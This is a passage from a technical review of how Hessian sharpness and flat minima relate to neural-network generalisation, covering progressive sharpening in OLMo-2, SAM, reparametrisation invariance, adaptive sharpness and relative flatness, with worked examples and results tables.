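OLMo-2 7B is a seven-billion-weight language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Its developers trained it first on 4 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mixture. Kalra and colleagues found that $\lambda_c$ dropped quickly early in the first stage, then rose through the rest of that stage and the second. They describe the rise as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at this scale.

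The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which would raise the stability limit and could also explain the rise in $\lambda_c$. The measurements do not show whether the model was at the edge of stability, because they used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the limit. Adam's running averages also had to be rebuilt from 100 steps of gradients without updating the weights. Because $\lambda_c$ depends on the direction of the update, some of the rise could also come from updates turning towards directions of higher curvature. Measuring the preconditioned eigenvalue at a few checkpoints would help separate the two explanations.

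#### How much old data to mix in

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can make it forget what it learned before, and a common remedy is to mix in some of the original data. Kalra and colleagues choose the proportion using relative critical sharpness. They take the update direction $\Delta$ from the fine-tuning loss and measure how far the model can move along it before another loss, such as the loss on the original data, starts to rise.

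They computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of its original web text and mathematics. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for the web text as for the other tasks. When it was almost all web text, the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks limited the learning rate instead. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, which suggested that this mixture would allow the largest learning rate without harming any task.

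To check the suggestion, they trained the model on one billion tokens for each of several mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but these settings hurt scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best compromise was near 60% web text, at a learning rate of 0.00003.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of benchmarks, and the best compromise depends on how much a user values each score. The method's prediction for the model's full second-stage mixture was about 60% web text, compared with the 47% the developers used. The researchers did not test this prediction by training.

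The name "sharpness" is also slightly misleading here. If $g_1$ and $H_1$ are the gradient and Hessian of the original loss, the quadratic approximation gives

$$\lambda_c^{1\to2}\approx\frac{\Delta^{\top}H_1\Delta}{g_1^{\top}\Delta}$$

when the denominator is positive. The value is large if the original loss curves steeply along the update, but also if the update barely reduces that loss in the first place. A tenfold difference between tasks could therefore come from conflicting gradients, with no difference in curvature. That does not make the measure less useful for choosing a mixture, since both problems limit how far the model can safely move.

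### What happens when the learning rate drops?

Experiments have given conflicting results on how cutting the learning rate affects the large eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues saw them shrink substantially in a ResNet-32. They call the result "extremely surprising", because many researchers expected a lower learning rate to let the weights settle into sharper minima. Cohen and colleagues saw $\lambda_{\max}$ rise in two small networks, and Kalra and colleagues saw the preconditioned eigenvalue rise in their 100-million-weight transformer.

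| Network | Training method | Change in learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | SGD, batches of 128 | cut tenfold, from 0.1 | large eigenvalues shrank |
| Two small image classifiers | full-batch gradient descent | in one run, cut by a third | $\lambda_{\max}$ rose |
| Transformer | AdamW | gradual decay | preconditioned eigenvalue rose |

The transformer result does not directly contradict the ResNet-32 result, because the two experiments measured different quantities. If the curvature along a weight halves while Adam's divisor falls to a quarter of its value, the preconditioned eigenvalue doubles. Decaying the learning rate could therefore raise the preconditioned eigenvalue while lowering the ordinary one.

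The other two experiments both measured the ordinary Hessian. The size of the learning-rate cut does not explain their disagreement, since a tenfold cut leaves $\lambda_{\max}$ more room to rise than a cut of a third. The choice of loss alone does not explain it either, because Cohen and colleagues saw the rise with both squared error and cross-entropy.

Batch size is a more promising explanation. With batches of 128, random differences between batches keep the weights above the bottom of the loss valley. A lower learning rate lets them settle closer to the bottom, which typically makes the loss fall quickly and the predictions more confident. Under cross-entropy, more confident predictions reduce the curvature. Full-batch training doesn't have this noise, so progressive sharpening can resume.

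This effect was limited in the ResNet-32 run because Ghorbani and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the network towards roughly 90% confidence instead of 100%. In the two-class formula, raising confidence from 50% to 90% reduces $p(1-p)$ from 0.25 to 0.09, a factor of less than three. That could explain a moderate contraction but probably not a much larger one. Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison because it makes the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights.

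Neither result violates the stability limit. A lower learning rate permits a larger $\lambda_{\max}$ but doesn't require one. The batch-size explanation remains untested, though. A brief delay before sharpening resumed would not explain the ResNet-32 result, because the spectrum stayed stable after the learning-rate drop. A direct test would repeat the ResNet-32 run with batches ranging from 128 images to the full dataset, and track both $\lambda_{\max}$ and the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix without its confidence factor. If confidence is the cause, $\lambda_{\max}$ should fall after the drop in the small-batch runs, but the other eigenvalue should not.

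## Why might a flat minimum generalise better?

The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s. Its supporters argue that if a network is in a flat region, its weights can be specified less precisely, its loss rises less when the data change slightly, and its error has a tighter theoretical bound. Each argument also relies on an assumption besides low curvature. The experiments that made the idea popular were published between 2016 and 2020 and don't reflect its current standing. A later section covers tests on modern networks from 2022 onwards.

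### Fewer digits per weight

In the 1994 conference paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and the longer 1997 article *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber base their explanation on how precisely the weights must be specified. Weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, where a small error in a weight ruins the fit. The minimum description length principle favours the model with the shortest combined description of itself and its errors. On this view, a network that has memorised noise needs extra digits to store that noise.

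The curvature along each eigenvector of the Hessian determines how many bits it takes to specify the weights in that direction. If the loss may rise by at most $\tau$, the weights can move a distance $\sqrt{2\tau/\lambda}$ either way along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. For $\tau=0.02$, this distance is 0.02 when $\lambda=100$ and 0.2 when $\lambda=1$. The weights must therefore be specified ten times as precisely in the steeper direction, which takes $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ more bits.

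Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm looks for the largest box around the weights in which the training error stays tolerable. If $\Delta_i$ is the half-width of the box along weight $i$, the description length is $-\sum_i\log\Delta_i$ up to a constant. The algorithm adds an approximation of this length to the training error, and also makes the permitted change in each weight affect the outputs equally.

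In one experiment, ten pairs of networks were trained on 200 noisy points. No classifier could get below 9.27% error on this task. Ordinary training averaged 1.2 percentage points above that limit, and flat-minimum search averaged only 0.08. But the search had also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the improvement may have come from using a smaller network.

The box is a crude measure of flatness because its edges run parallel to the weight axes. In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, with a tolerance of 0.02, each weight can vary by only 0.095 inside the largest box, even though both can move by 0.45 along the diagonal flat direction. The formula also ignores the size of the weights, although 1,000 takes more digits to write to the nearest tenth than 1 does.

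*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) still relies on this argument to combine neural networks with scientific models, where a simple neural part leaves more for the scientific part to explain. Takeishi acknowledges that the benefit is not guaranteed without further assumptions about the data and the architecture. Flatness with respect to the scientific constants is undesirable, because it means the data cannot determine them.

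### Test loss as a shifted training loss

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates another argument with a sketch of a flat and a sharp minimum. Suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted by a distance $s$. At the training minimum, the test loss is then $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$ above its lowest nearby value, where $\lambda$ is the curvature along the shift. With $s=0.1$, this gap is 0.5 for $\lambda=100$ and 0.005 for $\lambda=1$.

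This conclusion depends on both minima shifting by the same distance. If switching to new data instead adds the same small slope $b$ to the loss at both, each minimum moves by $b/\lambda$ and the penalty is $b^2/(2\lambda)$. With $b=1$, the penalty is 0.005 for the sharp minimum and 0.5 for the flat one, the reverse of the first result.

In classical statistics, the two effects cancel when the loss is a negative log-probability, the model can represent the true rule, and $m$ examples are enough to determine the weights accurately. The slope $b$ then has variance of about $\lambda/m$, so the expected penalty is about $1/(2m)$ per direction, whatever the curvature. Networks with more weights than examples do not meet these conditions, so the calculation doesn't settle the question for them. But it does show that anyone arguing that flat minima generalise better must explain why sharp minima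 would shift as far as flat ones.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory gives an upper bound on the average test loss of a network whose weights carry random noise. The bound grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy trained weights and a prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, use Gaussian noise $\nu$ of variance $\sigma^2$ on every weight and a prior of the same variance centred at zero. The divergence is then $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $m$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

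$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L_{\text{test}}(w+\nu)]\le L(w)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)]-L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}}+4\sqrt{\frac1m\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The Hessian enters through the expected sharpness, which to second order is the average effect of weight noise given in the first section:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[g^{\top}\nu+\tfrac12\nu^{\top}H\nu\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

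The gradient term averages to zero, and the rest is the Hutchinson calculation with variance $\sigma^2$ instead of 1. A smaller trace therefore tightens the bound if everything else stays the same.

The size of the weights matters just as much. More noise raises the expected sharpness but lowers the last term. Choosing the best $\sigma$ and dropping the logarithm, which is usually small by comparison, gives approximately

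$$L(w)+3\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Choosing $\sigma$ after seeing the data requires a small correction. The trace and the squared length of the weights appear only as a product, so halving the trace while doubling $\lVert w\rVert^2$ changes nothing.

The bound can also be too loose to be informative. With $\mathrm{tr}(H)=1{,}000$, $\lVert w\rVert^2=100$ and 50,000 examples, it allows a test loss up to 3.8 above the training loss, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Bringing the added term below 1 would require more than 2.7 million examples. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a network with a worse bound may still have a lower test loss.

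Neyshabur and colleagues found that both parts of the bound were needed in practice. They trained VGG networks on true or random CIFAR-10 labels. Some networks trained on random labels looked flatter when judged only by how far the loss could rise under the worst small change to the weights. Expected sharpness and weight size together distinguished the two groups correctly. This combined measure did not fully explain a separate test on MNIST, where wider networks generalised better but the measure stopped improving beyond 128 hidden units. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes this study as primarily qualitative.

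### Large and small batches

Keskar and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence. They trained six networks with the Adam optimiser, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They ran each setting five times, training until the loss stopped improving.

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" measured worst-case sharpness because computing Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation. It let each weight $w_i$ move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, with $\epsilon=0.001$, and searched for the largest rise in the loss. It then divided this rise by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100. For small enough $\epsilon$, the result is related to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$.

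| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Worst-case sharpness, small batch | Worst-case sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
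| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues found that large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy than small batches in all six cases they tested. They suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins.

However, a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, worst-case sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. In the deep CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose only 33-fold, but accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

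A further experiment in the same paper weakens the causal interpretation. When Keskar and colleagues added rotated, shifted and mirrored images to the training data, the accuracy gap disappeared, but the large-batch minimum did not become flat. The deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones, while the worst-case sharpness of the large-batch solution was still 271.

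Batch size also changes the number of training steps. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes about 195 steps with batches of 256 and ten with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the accuracy gap to this shortage of steps and closed it by adjusting the training schedule. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) also cites ImageNet training that used batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, using a larger learning rate with a gradual warm-up. Batch size can therefore affect both curvature and accuracy without one causing the other.

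### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on a much larger set of networks. They varied seven training choices with three options each, giving $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000.

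They aimed to stop training every network at the same training loss, 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss could predict the generalisation gap. They also folded batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights before measuring anything, since rescaling normalised layers can change curvature without changing the function the network computes.

For each measure, the study compared networks that differed in only one training choice. The score is a rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A score of 1 means the network with the higher value always had the larger generalisation gap.

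All three sharpness measures in the table are based on the size of the weight change that raises the training error to about 10%. The first uses random changes, as in the PAC-Bayes bound, and the other two use the worst-case change. The first two also include the overall size of the weights, while the third measures the change relative to each weight's own size.

| Choice varied | Random changes | Worst change | Worst change, relative to each weight |
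|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.08 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Sharpness measures did best overall. The relative version scored 0.52, meaning it put about 76% of the pairs in the right order. A standard measure based on the product of the layers' largest singular values scored −0.43, meaning it put most pairs in the wrong order.

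This is good evidence of a correlation in small image classifiers, but weaker evidence that sharpness explains generalisation. Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much each measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better, once up to two of the training choices are known. The relative measure scored highest, but in the least favourable case it removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty. The results also provide little evidence about $\lambda_{\max}$ or the trace, because all three measures use changes large enough to cause classification errors.

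#### What an average can hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging a measure's scores across settings. A measure that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of 10%. That low average makes it look like a good predictor, but the tenth setting is a counterexample to it as an explanation of generalisation.

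"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or images of house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in one respect: width, depth, learning rate, training-set size or dataset. The paper repeated the training with ten random seeds and discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. For changes in width, this left 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

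Every measure had at least one setting in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds. One PAC-Bayes measure that accounts for weight size correctly predicted the effect of increasing depth from three to four but failed completely when depth increased from four to five. Most of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Most measures predicted the effect of changes in training-set size well.

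It is fair to judge a causal explanation by whether it fails in even one of hundreds of settings, because an explanation should hold wherever its conditions do. That standard is harsh for a practical diagnostic, which only has to work where people use it. The two studies are also hard to compare directly, because most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout and those in the 2020 study did not.

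### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Correlations across trained networks cannot show what would happen if someone made a particular network flatter. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, tried this directly. Instead of the loss at the current weights, their method, known as SAM, tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$:

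$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum at every step would be too slow, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ and move uphill to $w+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
2. Compute the gradient there, return to $w$, and use the new gradient for an ordinary training step.

Each SAM update takes two gradient computations. To keep the CIFAR comparison fair, Foret and colleagues trained networks without SAM for either the same number of epochs or twice as many, and reported the better result. The table shows test error. For ImageNet, it uses the epoch count that worked best for each method.

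| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, 200 epochs | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet with heavy regularisation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |

The gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, a ResNet-32 reached 48.2% accuracy on clean test data with ordinary training and 90.5% with SAM.

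SAM also lowered curvature. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, $\lambda_{\max}$ at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Near a minimum, SAM's uphill step keeps the weights bouncing back and forth across it. With a small learning rate $\eta$, each update multiplies $w_1^2-w_2^2$ by about $1-2\eta\rho^2$, so the weights slowly become equal in size. Starting near $(2,\,0.5)$ with $\eta=\rho=0.1$, SAM halves this difference within a few hundred steps and lowers $\lambda_{\max}$ from 4.25 to about 2.7. Ordinary gradient descent with the same learning rate would settle near its starting point.

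### Does SAM work because it finds flat minima?

In the two-weight example, SAM lowers $\lambda_{\max}$ without improving generalisation, because the network computes the same function at every minimum along the curve. (The next section examines this problem in general.) SAM can therefore lower both curvature and test error without the first reduction causing the second.

The noisy-label results suggest that SAM may instead help by keeping the network from fitting wrong labels during training, whatever the curvature at the end. Another result from Foret and colleagues fits poorly with the simple explanation. The uphill step depends on $w$, so the exact gradient of SAM's approximate objective includes second derivatives, which the standard method drops. Restoring them should minimise that objective more accurately, but it made test performance worse in an initial experiment.

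SAM also worked better when it calculated a separate uphill step for each small group of examples than when larger groups shared one. Foret and colleagues call the corresponding measure $m$-sharpness, where $m$ is now the group size. They found that it predicted the generalisation gap better when the groups were smaller, although their theoretical bound uses the whole training set.

This finding may be about which kind of flatness matters. Suppose a network with one output fits its data perfectly under squared error. If the whole training set shares one step of length $\rho$, the highest nearby loss is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. If each example has its own step, the loss of example $i$ rises by about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2$, and the average over examples is $\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The advantage of small groups could therefore mean that the trace matters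 more than the largest eigenvalue, or it could come from some other effect of treating examples separately.

Later measurements cast doubt on whether SAM finds flatter minima. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet, VGG and vision-transformer classifiers with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. The regularised networks often generalised better but had sharper minima. This does not directly contradict the drop in $\lambda_{\max}$ from 24 to 1.0, because Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness differently. They used the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness, which do not change under certain rescalings of the layers, and the average change in loss under small changes to the weights.

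Differences in confidence could explain part of their result. A network trained without regularisation often fits its training data more closely, and very confident predictions reduce the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The network could then look flatter because it has overfitted.

Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wen and others as arguing that SAM does not necessarily find flatter minima. Its title states a broader conclusion: *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. SAM's gains are strong evidence that the method is useful, but they do not show that flatness is the reason. A cleaner test would compare SAM with another method that reaches the same training loss and measured curvature. If SAM still generalised better, flatness by that measure could not be the whole explanation.

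## Can the Hessian change while the network's function stays the same?

The Hessian of a network can change by any factor while the network computes the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Two copies of one function have the same test error, so a large eigenvalue cannot by itself indicate poor generalisation. In classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the curvature can also shrink towards zero while every decision stays the same. Later measures of flatness correct for some of these effects, but each has limits.

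### Rescaling the weights

In the two-weight network, every point with $w_1w_2=1$ computes the function $y=x$, and the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue there, $\lambda_{\max}$, is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. It equals 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$, about 50 times as large for the same function. It grows without limit further along the curve.

A change of weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a reparametrisation. ReLU networks have many, because $\max(0,\alpha z)=\alpha\max(0,z)$ for any $\alpha>0$. Multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ therefore has no effect on the output. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two layers' weights, then $L(\theta_1,\theta_2)=L(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$, and differentiating twice gives the Hessian at the new weights:

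$$H'=DHD,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer's block is divided by $\alpha^2$, the second layer's block is multiplied by $\alpha^2$, and the blocks that link them stay the same. With $\alpha=10$, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}$. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so a single positive diagonal entry in the second layer's block is enough to make $\lambda_{\max}$ arbitrarily large as $\alpha$ increases. At a minimum of the loss, the trace is at least $\lambda_{\max}$, so it grows too.

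In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian at a minimum has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, some equivalent network has at least $r-n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any chosen value. This guarantees nothing when $n_{\min}$ is at least $r$, as in the 784-input linear network discussed earlier, where the rank at a perfect fit is 7,840 but the smallest layer has 10,000 weights.

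Measuring the volume of the whole low-loss region doesn't avoid the problem. In the two-weight network with a tolerance of 0.02, the region around $(1,1)$ is the strip where $w_1w_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Its height at $w_1$ is $0.4/w_1$, so its area is infinite. Every minimum on the curve lies in this same strip.

#### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights that feed it, so multiplying them by $\alpha$ divides the curvature with respect to them by $\alpha^2$. This can flatten a normalised layer without sharpening any other, whereas rescaling two ReLU layers flattens one and sharpens the other.

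Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness means little without a specified parametrisation. They do not dispute the finding from earlier experiments that solutions that generalised well tended to be flatter.

### Scaling the outputs of a classifier

A classifier with one weight shows the problem with cross-entropy. It predicts the sign of $wx$, and in every training example $x$ is either $1$ or $-1$ and the label equals $x$. The training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ and its second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the probability of the correct class. If 10% of new examples have the opposite label, the test loss exceeds the training loss by $0.1w$.

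| Weight $w$ | Probability $p$ | Curvature | Test error | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10% | 1.0 |

The decisions are the same in every row. From the first row to the last, the curvature falls by a factor of 2,300 while the gap in loss grows fivefold. Anyone who took low curvature as a good sign would choose the most overconfident classifier. Training moves in this direction by itself, because a classifier that already fits its data can always lower its loss by enlarging its outputs.

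*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) extends the argument to deep networks. When the loss is small, the Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by a decaying exponential. As the weights grow, the exponential shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the Hessian shrinks. For the toy loss $e^{-w_1w_2w_3}$ with three equal weights $w$, the trace is $3w^4e^{-w^3}$, which is 1.10 at $w=1$ and 0.016 at $w=2$.

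By this argument, weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually improves generalisation, should also increase curvature. Granziol found that it did in every network tested. The Frobenius norm in the table is the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, up to scaling.

| Network and data | Held-out accuracy, without → with weight decay | Curvature, without → with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
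| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.5% → 94.1% | $\lambda_{\max}$: 12.3 → 15.8 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4% → 96.7% | Frobenius norm: 0.12 → 0.16 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 77.4% | Frobenius norm: 0.00005 → 0.003 |
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | more than 5 points higher | $\lambda_{\max}$: almost 30 times as large |

The effect was not limited to weight decay. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-16 trained with Gadam, a variant of Adam that averages the weights over many steps, generalised better than one trained with SGD, although its $\lambda_{\max}$ was almost 40 times as large. Both networks had training accuracy above 99.6%.

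Confidence may not explain all of this. In networks with batch normalisation, weight decay also shrinks the normalised weights, which raises the curvature even if no output changes. Logistic regression has no such layers, and its $\lambda_{\max}$ rose by only 29%. The result also depends on the state of the normalisation layers during the measurement. When Granziol switched them to the fixed averages used for prediction, the WideResNet ratio rose from almost 30 to nearly 1,000.

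These experiments are strong evidence against comparing raw curvature between networks trained with different weight decay, but they don't show whether curvature is informative among networks with similar weight sizes and confidence.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed measuring each weight's change relative to its size. Their adaptive sharpness is

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w+r\odot|w|)-L(w),$$

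where $r$ lists the relative changes and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A relative change of 0.1 moves a weight of 10 by 1 and a weight of 0.1 by 0.01.

To see why rescaling has no effect, let $c$ be a list of positive factors such that $c\odot u$ and $u$ give the same function for every $u$. After rescaling, the weights are $c\odot w$, and the relative change $r$ leads to

$$c\odot w+r\odot|c\odot w|=c\odot(w+r\odot|w|).$$

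The right-hand side is a rescaled copy of the old perturbed weights, so it has the same loss. Every $r$ therefore produces the same loss before and after rescaling, so the maximum loss and the average over random $r$ are also unchanged.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for small $\rho$ at a minimum, worst-case adaptive sharpness equals $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H\odot|w||w|^{\top}$. Average-case adaptive sharpness uses the trace of the same matrix, $\sum_iH_{ii}w_i^2$, instead of the eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, this matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ at every minimum with positive weights, so its largest eigenvalue and trace are both 2 at $(1,1)$ and at $(10,\,0.1)$.

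Kwon and colleagues compared the ordinary and adaptive versions of worst-case sharpness by their rank correlation with the generalisation gap.

| Choice varied | Worst-case sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Learning rate | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Weight decay | −0.30 | 0.53 |
| Dropout | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| All networks together | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Almost all the improvement within single choices comes from weight decay, which most directly changes the size of the weights. The negative correlation in the middle column also agrees with Granziol's finding. The results are much less favourable for large modern networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found no reliable link between adaptive sharpness and test error.

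#### What adaptive sharpness does not correct

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. In the one-weight classifier, the relevant quantity is $w^2p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.42 at $w=2$ to 0.0045 at $w=10$.

Adaptive sharpness can also change under reparametrisations that mix weights instead of scaling them. For example, suppose a linear network with two hidden units and output $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)x$ is trained on $x=1$, $y=1$. Rotating the weights from $a=b=(1,0)$ to $a=b=(0.71,\,0.71)$ leaves the function unchanged. The ordinary trace stays at 2, but average-case adaptive sharpness, in units of $\tfrac12\rho^2$, falls from 2 to 1, so the adaptive measure does worse than the trace on this reparametrisation.

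Transformers have this symmetry because an attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both leaves it unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues check that adaptive sharpness is unaffected when one matrix grows and the other shrinks by the same factor, but this rescaling is only part of the symmetry. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers has to treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point.

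### Logit normalisation

A classifier's logits are its outputs before conversion to probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues remove the scale of the logits by dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes, a method they credit to Tsuzuku and others. For example, the logits $(3,0,0)$ and $(30,0,0)$ both become $(2.12,0,0)$. Scaling the output layer then doesn't change the loss, and combining this method with adaptive sharpness accounts for both kinds of scaling.

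The method fails for a network with two logits. Their standard deviation is half the distance between them, so after normalisation they are always 2 apart. Every correctly classified example then has the same loss, 0.127, however close it lies to the decision boundary. The normalised loss is flat almost everywhere, so its Hessian is zero there and gives no information about the network.

The method can be used with more classes, but the gradient of the normalised loss may not be zero at the trained weights, because training minimised the ordinary loss. Worst-case sharpness with a small radius can then reflect slope more than curvature.

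### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from a reason why flatness might matter and derive a measure from it. They take one layer with weight matrix $w$ and input features $\phi$. Changing the features by a matrix $A$ has the same effect as changing the weights:

$$w(\phi+A\phi)=(w+wA)\phi .$$

A suitable change of weights therefore has the same effect on the loss as a slight change in the features. If nearby features have the same correct label, the loss after this change measures how well the network performs on unseen examples close to the training data.

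For a layer with one output and $d$ features, a random orthogonal $A$ scaled by $\delta$ changes the weights by a vector of length $\delta\lVert w\rVert$ in a random direction. At a minimum, this raises the loss by about $\tfrac{\delta^2}{2d}\lVert w\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ on average. For several outputs the corresponding quantity is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}(w_s\cdot w_{s'})\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

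where $w_s$ holds the weights into output $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives that pair those weights with the weights into $s'$. Scaling the layer by $\alpha$ multiplies the first factor by $\alpha^2$ and divides the second by $\alpha^2$. In the two-weight network, $\kappa$ for either layer is $w_1^2w_2^2=1$ at every minimum.

Rescaling individual features can still change $\kappa$. With squared error, the weights $(1,1)$ and features $(1,1)$ give $\kappa=2\times2=4$. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 keeps the output at 2 but raises $\kappa$ to $1.01\times101\approx102$. Petzka and colleagues solve this by first rescaling each feature according to its variance over the training set.

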